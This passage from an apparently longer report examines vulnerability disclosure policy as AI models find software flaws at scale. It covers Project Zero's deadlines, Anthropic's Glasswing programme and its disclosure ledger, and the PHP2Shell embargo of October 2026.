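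Linux developers had to work in public, and outsiders noticed a large, hurried change to the core of the system with no convincing explanation. In late December, an AMD engineer hinted at the reason in a message. The Register, a technology news site, reported the flaw on 2 January. Google and the chip makers published the next day, 216 days after Horn's first report. Even with that much time, some of Intel's early updates made computers restart unexpectedly, and the company told customers to stop installing them.

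Publishing on day 90 would have been worse, since it would have exposed nearly everyone in order to pressure a few companies that were already working on a fix. But the long secrecy also carried risks. By the time the flaws became public, three other groups had independently found one or both of them, so an attacker could have done so too, and the firms left out had no chance to prepare. Nobody has found a good rule for choosing which firms to tell. Project Zero normally refuses to share reports with affected third parties because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent choices about whom to include.

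### Announcing that a report exists

A milder version of this problem arises whenever one company builds another's code into its product. The maintainers of the file server may fix their program in a week, while the storage-box vendor doesn't notice the fix for three months. Willis (2025) calls this delay the upstream patch gap. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which, within about a week of reporting a flaw, it announces the affected vendor and product and the date the 90 days will end.

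The storage-box vendor can then ask the maintainers what is coming, and everyone else can see how long the fix takes. Willis argued that the notice would not help attackers because it contains no technical details. The security writer Bruce Schneier said he had "mixed feelings" about the change in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier on Security, 2025).

Willis's argument is strong for a product like Windows, where knowing that another flaw exists is almost useless to an attacker. It is weaker for a small component such as libhevc, a video-decoding library that Project Zero named in two reports in October 2026, because an attacker can work out where to look from the name alone.

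### Flaws found by Big Sleep

The 2025 trial also covered Big Sleep, an AI agent that Project Zero built with Google DeepMind to search for unknown flaws. Google therefore applied the same rules to flaws found by its AI as to those found by its human researchers. Google reports the flaw privately, publicly lists the report, and publishes the details after 90 days or after the time allowed for patching.

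In July 2025 Google said its AI tool Big Sleep had found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, according to The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*. Google said that only attackers had known about the flaw until then, and that they were preparing to use it. The first 20 findings on Big Sleep's public list followed in August, according to iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI*. Google doesn't seem to have announced a later total.

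That autumn, a Big Sleep report of a flaw in FFmpeg started a dispute. FFmpeg is written largely by volunteers, and a vast number of other products use it to play and convert video. According to It's FOSS, the faulty code decoded a format from a 1995 Star Wars game and affected the first 10 to 20 frames. FFmpeg's developers objected to a company as rich as Google sending them AI-found flaws with a disclosure deadline. Slashdot's *FFmpeg To Google* sums up their demand as that Google either fund them or stop sending bug reports. The volunteer who maintained libxml2, a library in all major browsers, had already resigned over the unpaid work of handling security reports.

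An old game format can still matter, because an attacker may be able to send a file in that format to someone who has never heard of the game. But the developers had found a real weakness in the deadline. The deadline works on the storage-box vendor because delay costs it money. Volunteers have no sales to lose and no engineers to move from another product, so the same threat mostly takes up their evenings or drives them to quit.

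Google has responded by contributing fixes and funding. By October 2025, its AI agent CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects over six months, according to Google DeepMind (2025). Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* describes the company's contribution to a fund that helps maintainers deal with flaws found by AI. A fix saves maintainers more work than a report alone, though they still have to check that it doesn't break anything.

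Google can deal with flaws in its own software more easily because it can find them, fix them and release the fixes without persuading anyone else. SecurityWeek reported that after Google set an AI system based on its Gemini model to search Chrome, two releases of the browser in 2026 contained 1,072 security fixes, more than the previous 23 releases combined. But in October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products through its reward programme after invalid AI-generated submissions from outside the company overwhelmed reviewers, according to Markovic (2026), *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*.

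### Sixty days, then thirty

On 13 November 2026 Project Zero abandoned the extra 30 days it had allowed for installing patches. Under the new policy, announced by Silvanovich (2026) in *Policy and Disclosure*, it publishes a flaw's details on day 90, even if the vendor patched it earlier or has not patched it at all. Project Zero also ended the 14-day extension, so a vendor whose fix is due two days late can no longer delay publication. Anthropic has adopted limits of 30 and 45 days for some purposes, while OpenAI sets no fixed limit.

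This same rule failed to speed up vendors in 2020, but the case for it has changed. Silvanovich argues that an attacker with an AI model can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details for another month gives users a false sense of safety. Days later, Riley (2026) reported in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that Google had seen this done with no human involved. Silvanovich also thinks attackers are now more likely to find a flaw independently. Her team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it has no time to negotiate over each one.

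Vendors told Project Zero that cutting the deadline immediately would expose users while companies were still improving their systems. They also warned that engineers would fix the flaws it reported ahead of more severe ones, and that companies with no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying. The gradual schedule is meant to address these objections, but judging by current figures, it will probably be hard to meet. By 3 November 2026, the 90 days had run out on 46 of the flaws Project Zero reported that year. The table shows how many of those flaws vendors fixed within each limit, using the dates in Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*.

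| Limit | Fixed in time | Not fixed in time |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 37 | 9 |
| 60 days | 21 | 25 |
| 30 days | 15 | 31 |

Vendors were working to a 90-day limit, so some could probably have patched faster. But if even a quarter of future reports miss the shorter limits, Project Zero will publish many more unpatched flaws. It has said in the past that doing so hardly helps attackers. That claim depended on such cases being rare and exploits being hard to write. The speed of AI is a reason to hurry vendors, but it also makes publishing unpatched flaws more dangerous.

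Silvanovich rejects a longer deadline for less severe flaws because severity does not affect how likely attackers are to find them. That is true, but severity does affect how much harm attackers can do with them. A vendor with ten engineers and thirty reports has to choose which to fix first, and a single deadline for all of them does not help it choose.

### A referee that also competes

Google competes in phones, browsers and cloud services with the companies whose flaws it publishes. Apple received 44 of the 107 reports that Project Zero listed in 2026 up to early November. There may be a good technical reason, since most of them concerned code that handles images, a common target in attacks on phones. But Project Zero's choice of where to search also determines which companies face a deadline.

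Project Zero says that Google's product teams normally get no early access to its reports on other companies' software, and that it reports flaws in Google's products through the same channels an outsider would use. Other companies can't easily check the claim about early access, but they can check the deadlines because the team publishes them for Google as well.

In those records, Google missed the 90-day limit more often than other vendors did. Its products, such as Android, Pixel phones and Chrome's JavaScript engine, accounted for ten of the 46 reports in the table, and six of those ten missed the limit, compared with three of the 36 for all other vendors combined. The year before, three flaws in a Pixel component called BigWave had taken about 200 days each, according to Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025*. The numbers are small, but they are evidence against the suspicion that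 Project Zero hides Google's failures. They also suggest that Google's phone teams will find the new schedule as difficult as anyone, since Google fixed only two of its ten flaws within 30 days, both in Chrome.

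## Anthropic's disclosure programme for flaws found by Claude

Anthropic sent open-source maintainers more than 5,000 reports in about a year, all about flaws that its Claude models had flagged. Google's Project Zero listed 107 reports in the first ten months of 2026. Anthropic also held tens of thousands of other possible flaws that no outside firm had checked. Its disclosure policy is much like Google's, but at this volume a flaw can wait months before anyone reports it, and the disclosure deadline doesn't start until then.

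### A model kept for defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that had proved unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws. The company withheld it from general release and gave it to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), named 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

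Anthropic planned to give defenders a head start. It expected other companies to build equally capable models before long, and thought some might release them without safeguards. Until then, partners could search their own products and the open-source code they relied on, and patch what they found. One flaw described in the announcement was 16 years old, in a line of FFmpeg's code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

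Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June by adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October it moved Glasswing's members into a larger scheme, in which security professionals apply for one of three levels of access. The models it offers to everyone block most cybersecurity work (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

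Anthropic's partners have found far more flaws than Anthropic has. They verified at least 129,000 between April and July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). Anthropic's public dashboard covers only the open-source projects that Anthropic scans itself, so outsiders can follow only a small share of the flaws Claude has found.

### From candidate to publication

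Suppose Claude scans the hospitals' file server and notices the missing password check. Anthropic adds the finding to a list of candidates, which includes every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produces. Nobody has checked the finding at this point. Anthropic gives priority to checking candidates that seem critical or high in severity.

Anthropic then passes the finding to one of six outside security firms, which tries to reproduce the problem on its own copy of the server. If the flaw is real, the firm rates its severity and writes a report for the maintainers. Someone also checks whether a fix already exists. The report states that an AI found the flaw and, where possible, includes a suggested patch.

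Once the three volunteers respond to the report, the dashboard lists the flaw as acknowledged. The flaw's status changes to "patched upstream" when they release a fix. After a further wait, Anthropic publishes the technical details on a page for that flaw.

Anthropic sends some findings straight to maintainers without an independent check by the outside firms, in some cases because the maintainers have asked for everything Claude finds. A volunteer who gets one of these reports may have to do that check before starting on a fix.

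### What the counts leave out

Anthropic (2026) gave these figures on the dashboard as of 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Reported after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without that review | 3,225 |
| Total reported, across 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
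| Known to have a patch | 629 |

About 28,000 candidates had neither gone through an outside review nor reached a maintainer directly. They cannot all be counted as flaws. The firms confirmed 94% of what they reviewed, but Anthropic sends them the most serious-looking findings first, and the rest may be less reliable. The 94% also includes flaws that someone else had already reported, and flaws the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker can't normally reach the faulty code.

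The table also shows a gap between confirming flaws and reporting them. Firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers by that route. Some of the other 4,147 are duplicates of known problems, and Anthropic may have reported others directly. But it acknowledges that many confirmed flaws remain unreported because it lacks the capacity. In May, a progress report also called *Project Glasswing* (2026) put the number of confirmed, unreported flaws of high or critical severity at 827.

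The total of 5,087 reports probably includes reports of flaws that don't exist. Anthropic calls them all vulnerabilities in its headline, but it sent 63% of them without an outside review and warns on the dashboard that these may contain false positives. The total was higher in October. Anthropic then discovered that many of its reports described flaws it had already reported under another entry, and stopped counting them, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). Some maintainers had presumably spent time on the same flaw twice.

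An acknowledgement means only that a maintainer responded. A patch is better evidence, and Anthropic considers patches a more reliable measure of its impact than confirmed findings. But a patch on the dashboard doesn't mean that hospitals or other users have installed it. The patch count can also be too low, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it and Anthropic then has to find the change.

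In May, when maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, Anthropic said the number was low because it was missing some silent fixes, maintainers were overloaded, and most reports were still within their 90 days. The last reason no longer explains much. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for flaws reported by 22 May, more than 900 of the 1,596 would still have had no known patch after five months. Some were duplicates or false alarms, but many of the rest must have been waiting for a patch.

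The backlog of candidate flaws awaiting human review is also growing. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports just over 29,000 candidates as of 8 October, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. Less than a month later, there were almost 9,000 more candidates, but people had reviewed only a few hundred more. Anthropic (2026) conceded when it announced its wider cybersecurity programme that October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

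### What the ledger of hashes proves

Anthropic uses hash commitments to show that it has these findings without revealing them to attackers. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, it writes a record that includes the project's name, the flaw's location, the severity ratings and the steps for reproducing the problem. It then runs the record through SHA-3-512, a standard function that turns any document into a fixed-length string of characters, and posts the string in a public ledger.

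The string works as a fingerprint of the record. Changing one letter of the record produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to write two records that produce the same one. The string doesn't help an attacker, who could confirm a guess only by getting the whole record exactly right. When the disclosure window closes, Anthropic releases the record, and anyone can run it through the same function and check that the result matches the published string.

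A match proves that Anthropic had written that exact record by the time the string appeared. Anthropic therefore can't wait for another researcher to announce a flaw and then claim to have found it earlier, or quietly lower a severity rating that proved embarrassing. The ledger's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the string first appeared, so an outsider who wants to verify a date needs a saved copy of the ledger from that time.

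The ledger cannot show that Anthropic entered every finding. If the company left out the file-server flaw, outsiders couldn't tell from the ledger, because they don't know how many entries there should be. The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November, far fewer than there were candidates, because it excludes findings that Anthropic does not plan to report.

The ledger also doesn't show why a particular flaw is still secret. Until a maintainer is told about a flaw, the public sees only the string and a date, so an entry for a flaw that Anthropic had decided to hold back would look the same as one awaiting disclosure. If Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing it, the public never learns what it contained. Anthropic might withdraw an entry for an ordinary reason, such as a duplicate or a correction to the record, but nobody outside can check the reason. An auditor with access to Anthropic's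 scanning records could answer both questions by comparing them with the ledger.

### From 90 days to 30

Anthropic originally followed the 90-day norm that Project Zero had made familiar. On 16 November 2026, three days after Project Zero announced its own shorter deadlines, Anthropic published new ones for reports sent from 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets out the changes:

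| Rule | Reports before 2027 | Reports from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of a critical or high-severity flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publication of any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Publication of a flaw already under attack | 7 days | 7 days |
| Turning to an outside coordinator if nobody replies | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

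Anthropic argues that the old limits assumed people would write fixes at human speed and nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in the meantime, and that neither assumption still holds. It says it now sees more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no rate.

The limits are more flexible than Project Zero's. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. Project Zero has just abolished its own 14-day extension. Anthropic will negotiate a separate timetable for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that can be fixed only by changing a technical standard. When the two sides disagree about severity, Anthropic usually accepts the maintainer's rating. A maintainer can therefore gain 15 days by rating a flaw medium instead of high, which gives an overworked volunteer a small incentive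 to choose the lower rating.

The new limits also exclude findings that no human has reviewed. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that Anthropic did not say which deadline applies to those. This exception could be large, because nearly two-thirds of the reports so far were sent without an outside review. If most of them had no human review at all, a similar stream of reports in 2027 would mostly fall outside the 30- and 45-day limits.

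The broadest exception is in the policy itself, under which Anthropic aims to publish on schedule "unless we determine a compelling security-related reason otherwise". For example, publishing a flaw in a hospital device on day 30 would be reckless if the only fix were a replacement part that took six months to make. But the policy does not define a compelling reason, specify who decides, or set a date to review the decision. A US agency that wants to keep a flaw secret must at least persuade other agencies, and the review board reconsiders the decision every year.

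Read literally, the exception covers only publication. Anthropic also aims to notify maintainers as soon as possible, with no similar exception. So it could delay telling the public about the file-server flaw but should still tell the volunteers. This protects users, although the word "aims" leaves room for delay.

The 30-day wait between a patch and the release of the flaw's details is harder to justify, because Mythos Preview quickly turned Firefox patches into exploits in Anthropic's own tests. Project Zero has already abolished its equivalent wait. Withholding the details does still slow attackers who have weaker tools.

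### Who gains from a shorter limit

A shorter limit is meant to reduce the time in which someone else can find a flaw before users have a patch. With a hypothetical yearly rediscovery rate of 50%, the chance that someone else finds the flaw is about 16% over 90 days and 6% over 30. If the maintainers of the file server release a patch on day 30 instead of day 90, the hospitals' risk falls by about ten percentage points. At a yearly rate of 90%, it falls further, from 43% to 17%.

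But if there is no patch on day 30, publication reveals to every attacker a flaw that probably only Anthropic and the maintainers knew about. Even at the 90% rate, there was an 83% chance that nobody else had found it. The shorter limit therefore helps users mainly when it speeds up a patch, and hurts many of them when it doesn't. That harm could be common, because only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported by November had a known patch.

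Some users benefit either way. Once a flaw is public, hospitals with skilled technicians can protect themselves, and companies that sell security monitoring can start looking for attacks. People who run software with paid, well-organised maintainers will often get fixes earlier. Anthropic reported in May that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average, well within 30 days.

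That average is less reassuring for a project with many reports. By November, Anthropic had sent each project seven or eight reports on average. If a small team needed two weeks for each and handled them one at a time, it would finish the last after about 15 weeks. Individual projects also differ widely from the averages. On the dashboard's public list, 13 CVE entries concern one cryptography library, wolfSSL.

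Companies that build open-source code into their products also lose time. The storage-box vendor used to have 45 days between the maintainers' patch and the release of full details. From January it will have 30 days to notice the patch, test it in the box and persuade hospitals to install it.

### The burden on maintainers

Maintainers with enough staff may welcome a large number of reports. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6, an older model than Mythos Preview, found a flaw in Firefox's JavaScript engine after searching for 20 minutes. By the time Anthropic's researchers had checked and submitted it, Claude had found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then asked the researchers to send all their findings in bulk without validating each one, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

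The two-week search led to 112 reports and 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Many of the other reports described bugs that had no effect on security. Mozilla could sort them because it has its own security engineers and an established system for tracking bugs. Its team told the researchers that a minimal test case, a detailed proof of concept and a suggested patch made the reports easy to trust. When it later tested Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws for a single version of Firefox.

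curl, a small project whose code for transferring data runs in billions of devices, had a very different experience. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's security reports looked like "AI slop", text that described a flaw convincingly but got the code wrong. Only about 5% of all reports were genuine vulnerabilities, and dismissing each of the others took several people's time. In January 2026 curl ended its cash rewards for reports, hoping to discourage people from sending whatever a chatbot produced.

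Anthropic argues that because models have improved, maintainers now receive high-quality reports where they used to get mostly slop. Its outside reviews support this for the findings they cover. But a good report can take more of a volunteer's time than a bad one, because a maintainer can dismiss a false alarm in an hour, while a real flaw needs a fix, tests, a new release and often a public warning. Several maintainers told Anthropic in May that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down.

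Anthropic agrees on a pace with maintainers before sending a large batch of reports, which spares the volunteers but doesn't remove the wait. If the file server's maintainers can handle two reports a month and Claude has found 20 flaws, the last report will reach them after about ten months, and the 30-day clock for that flaw starts only then. For the hospitals, the limit on that flaw is therefore about 11 months, though this is probably still better than sending the maintainers all 20 reports at once. Anthropic reports flaws that are under attack immediately.

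Projects that want to receive reports faster can join OSS Scanner, a free service that Anthropic launched in October. It sends the model's findings without human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes the service as meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, which rules out many of the volunteers with the longest backlogs.

Anthropic also offers eligible maintainers six months of its Claude Ultra subscription, and the patches it suggests can save maintainers work. In June the company joined about 20 founding members, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, in setting up Akrites, which gives critical open-source projects a shared team for responding to security reports. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclosure group disclose.io, describes Akrites as having a single standardised process. If it works, maintainers would no longer have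 to learn a different procedure for each AI company.

### Missed deadlines

About three weeks after Anthropic launched its dashboard in May, VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, checked whether the company was following its own rules. Ten findings had passed the 90-day limit and were still undisclosed, and 168 more would reach it within a month. Anthropic had announced 88 public advisories, but the ledger showed details of only 27 fixed flaws and had not changed since launch. A serious FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had publicised was missing from the ledger.

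Garrity also found the policy confusing. In one sentence Anthropic promised to publish details after 90 days or when a patch came out, whichever was sooner, but in another it told readers to expect a 45-day wait after the patch. Anthropic may have meant that it would publish a brief notice first and the full technical details later. The revised policy shortens both periods but keeps both sentences, so it is still unclear how they fit together.

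Some of these complaints no longer apply. By November the dashboard listed the FreeBSD flaw and many more CVE entries. But the complaint about deadlines proved justified. In its November announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that it still hadn't published some high- and critical-severity flaws it had reported to maintainers more than 90 days earlier, even though its deadline had passed. It gave those maintainers another 30 days but did not say how many flaws there were.

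Missing the deadline may well have protected users, since publishing would have exposed every unpatched flaw on the list. But a maintainer who has seen Anthropic let a 90-day limit pass has less reason to expect it to enforce a 30-day one. To be as strict as Project Zero, Anthropic would have to publish unpatched flaws on a much larger scale.

Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its candidates at the pace of its first two months. By the November figures, the number of reports had grown by about 21 a day since 22 May, and at that rate the remaining candidates would take more than four years. This estimate is rough, because many candidates will turn out to be false or duplicates, and Anthropic's removal of duplicates makes its pace look slower than it was. Still, other people with capable models are likely to find many of these flaws before Anthropic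 reports them. Garrity noticed that some maintainers had released a patch before Anthropic's report arrived, and that AISLE had found and helped fix one OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it.

*Anthropic, Mythos, and the Dark Reality No One Is Talking About* (2026), by a blogger with long experience of vulnerability databases, predicted much of this in April. It argued that vendors and the CVE system were already overwhelmed, so a tool that found many more flaws could do organisations as much harm as good. The low number of patches supports the warning about capacity, but it doesn't show that finding the flaws was a mistake, since attackers with similar models would have found some of them anyway.

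### Who hears about a flaw, and whose software comes first

At first, Glasswing's partners had to keep what they learned inside the programme. If a bank found a flaw in software that hospitals also used, the agreement could stop the bank from warning the hospitals. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others", according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*.

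Anthropic loosened its confidentiality rules for partners in May 2026. Partners may now share findings with other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public if they follow the usual norms of responsible disclosure. According to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*, Anthropic said that partners had originally asked for confidentiality and that it had adapted the agreements as the programme matured. That is plausible, since few companies would let an outside model search their code if other participants could talk about the results. But it also means that companies with an interest in hiding their flaws helped write the rules on who could be told about them.

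The new terms allow partners to share findings but don't require it, so a hospital outside the programme depends on a partner deciding to pass on a warning. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that each organisation can choose whether to share. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* adds that organisations inside the programme still learn what Mythos can find before everyone else does.

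Bruce Schneier and David Lie raised a more basic objection in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), written soon after the launch. They thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but objected to a private company deciding by itself which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. If it overlooked software in a hospital or a power grid, people who had no say in the decision would suffer the consequences. They wanted independent audits, mandatory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for outside researchers.

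Schneier and Lie's argument is strongest for specialised software. AI models work best on code that resembles their training data, such as browsers and popular open-source programs. The two expected Mythos to do worse on medical devices and industrial controls unless someone with expert knowledge guided it. An attacker might have that knowledge even if Anthropic's engineers didn't. Choosing the largest software makers as the first partners protected the most people quickly, but left out the specialists who could have helped secure the equipment that is hardest to patch.

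They also complained that Anthropic had published too little to judge the model by. Its claim to have found thousands of serious flaws rested on 198 manual reviews, in which experts agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating 89% of the time. Larger samples have since partly addressed this complaint. Outside firms found few false alarms among the findings they reviewed, but the severity ratings were less reliable. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, and confirmed that rating for only 62%. Cloudflare, one of the partners, considered the model's false-positive rate better than that of human testers, but warned that many findings still needed checking, especially in code written in older languages such as C.

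In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), the independent software developer Simon Willison defended the decision to withhold the model. A general release would have given it to attackers on the same day as to the people trying to patch flaws. Schneier and Lie did not dispute that Anthropic should hold it back, but they were concerned about who should choose the people allowed to use it. A restricted release requires someone to make that choice.

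Anthropic has since broadened the group of partners in the direction they wanted, adding more hospitals, utilities and organisations outside the United States. It still decides who qualifies. For most of the partners it added in June, it estimated that a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by the number of people at risk is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but it gives the hospitals' file server low priority. Amazon and Google, two of the launch partners, are also large investors in Anthropic. Both run systems that much of the world depends on and would probably have qualified under any fair rule, but only Anthropic knows which organisations it turned down. In its launch announcement, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large projects of this kind.

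## The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, patched two flaws that let a stranger take control of a web server without a password. A security firm had found one of them in August using an OpenAI model. Preparations then continued in secret for about two months and eventually involved close to 100 companies, but word leaked in the last few days. OpenAI has since proposed a five-stage plan for handling flaws like these. The plan sets no deadline for making a flaw public, though Project Zero and Anthropic both set one.

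### A flaw PHP already knew about

One of the two flaws known together as PHP2Shell had come up in 2024 during PHP's first outside security audit in several years. Every repair the developers considered could break existing websites, give attackers a new way to crash servers, or require changes to many add-ons that other people maintained. The security team decides by consensus and was afraid of shipping the wrong fix, according to a PHP Foundation statement quoted in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). Nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server, so the work stalled and restarted for months.

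*A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the foundation, a non-profit that pays some of PHP's developers, called this "a structural failure" and asked companies that rely on PHP to fund the language's security. A week before the patch, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) had described the people who handle PHP's flaws as a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time.

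### August to October

The work restarted because of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme in which security researchers use the company's models to help open-source projects. The researchers check findings, remove duplicates and write patches before maintainers see anything. SecurityWeek reported that more than 30 projects had signed up early on. This approach costs more than sending maintainers whatever a model finds. The security firm Trail of Bits assigned engineers full-time to 19 projects, and OpenAI counted hundreds of security issues and dozens of merged patches from the first round.

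The firm Calif audited PHP under the programme, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It soon asked Volker Dusch, an engineer on the foundation's security team, for an urgent meeting and already had a small working exploit, according to *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026). Another security company, Wiz, independently found and reported both flaws. Its researchers said exploiting them took "an exceptionally complex chain of steps", according to *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026).

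The new information about the older flaw in August was that somebody could exploit it. This is a problem for any team that fixes exploitable flaws first and leaves the rest, because a better model can suddenly make it possible to exploit a flaw the team had left.

OpenAI says it led the coalition that prepared the response, while PHP's maintainers led the fixes and the release. Wiz, Cloudflare and others contributed research and built protections in advance. The participants agreed to an embargo, under which they would keep the flaws secret until a set time and then release fixes together.

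### How the embargo broke

On Friday 16 October one of the original researchers told Chainguard, a company that supplies ready-made software packages, that something was coming in PHP. That night Chainguard found one of the flaws itself, using its own tools and an AI model with a basic prompt. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) retells this account from Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc. On Saturday Chainguard received the full details and began helping to test the fixes.

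Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws that same Saturday, four days before the patch, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). By Monday the news was leaking, and PHP's developers moved the release a day earlier, to 14:00 UTC on Wednesday 21 October.

Chainguard released its fixes early, publishing fixed versions of PHP for anyone to download at 07:41 UTC on Wednesday. Lorenc said that several security companies in the group had confirmed attacks by Tuesday night, that disclosure guidelines allow early release in that case, and that he told the group immediately. Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, replied that the companies had seen only people probing and trying to exploit the flaws, and that Chainguard had acted without communicating with the PHP team.

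Barnes sides with the foundation. He argues that somebody is always probing, so if probing can end an embargo, no embargo will last. Chainguard's customers gained about six hours, and distributors that were still packaging the fix had to rush. An attacker could also have compared Chainguard's fixed version with the old one to locate the flaws. But Lorenc's worry was reasonable, because his own company had just found one of the flaws in an evening and he couldn't know who else had. The main reasons to wait were that 100 organisations could act together and that the release was only hours away.

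PHP released the official fix at about 13:35 UTC, slightly early. Geniar (2026) kept a running log for administrators, *PHP CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619*. The researchers put up a website about the flaws 20 minutes after the release. Forty-five minutes later, Ubuntu's normal update tool still couldn't install the fix on the type of processor most servers use.

The NSA issued an advisory recommending the patches. Sabin reports that officials in countries including the United States and Japan told companies to apply them or consider taking their sites down. Some Wikipedia services and hundreds of other websites, including government ones, went offline.

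### What attackers have done since

By 22 October, Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit the flaws, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked, according to Constantin (2026) in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (the BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency). The security company CrowdSec had seen requests from 1,187 internet addresses by 25 October, and it blocked 17 of them before the flaws appeared in the CVE catalogue. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) found no mass exploitation and no public exploit that worked reliably on a default installation.

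On 28 October the US agency CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting both flaws and gave federal agencies until the next day to deal with them (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*). Corvin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls and entered a network connected to the US government. PHP's developers also disclosed a third flaw, but left it for a routine release because it needed "a very unlikely combination" of settings (Constantin, 2026, *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*).

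By the end of the month, Whittaker (2026) judged in *PHP had a rough week for security* that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. On 3 December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The small number of known break-ins doesn't settle that question, because the exploit could have been hard to build, the warnings could have worked, or both. The five days without a reliable public exploit suggest that attackers need longer to turn some patches into working exploits than Anthropic's Firefox tests imply.

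Nobody seems to have published a count of the servers still vulnerable. The number could be large because many servers run outdated versions of PHP, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026).

### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI published its plan on the day of the patch. It is meant for critical flaws that reach many products at once. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, sets out the stages:

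1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, work out how much harm it could do, and build and test a fix. They also have AI models attack the fix, looking for ways around it and for related flaws.
2. Selected organisations get early notice. A Linux distributor might adapt the fix to an older release, and a security company might write filters that block malicious traffic before it reaches a server.
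3. The group brings in governments. For PHP these included CISA, two White House bodies (the Super Intelligence Force and the national cyber director's office) and agencies abroad.
4. Once the fix and the release plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the patch is out, the group publishes guidance and keeps helping people install it.

To help decide who hears early, the group asks whether an organisation can protect others, how long it needs to act, and whether it can keep a secret. The group should treat comparable organisations alike, and the maintainers make the final decision. Each participant gets only the information its job requires, which might be a working exploit or a few signs of an attack to look for in network logs.

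The group would reconsider the timetable if someone used the flaw in an attack, if the flaw leaked, if a public patch revealed it, or if the fix stalled for so long that users were in more danger.

At least the second of these happened in October, and Lorenc and Adermann disagreed about the first. The plan as Zorz reports it doesn't say how much evidence of an attack is enough, and the embargo broke over this question. The maintainers have the final say, but they have limited power to enforce it on a company that found the flaw by itself. They could leave that company out next time, but its customers would then get their fixes late.

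### A policy without a date

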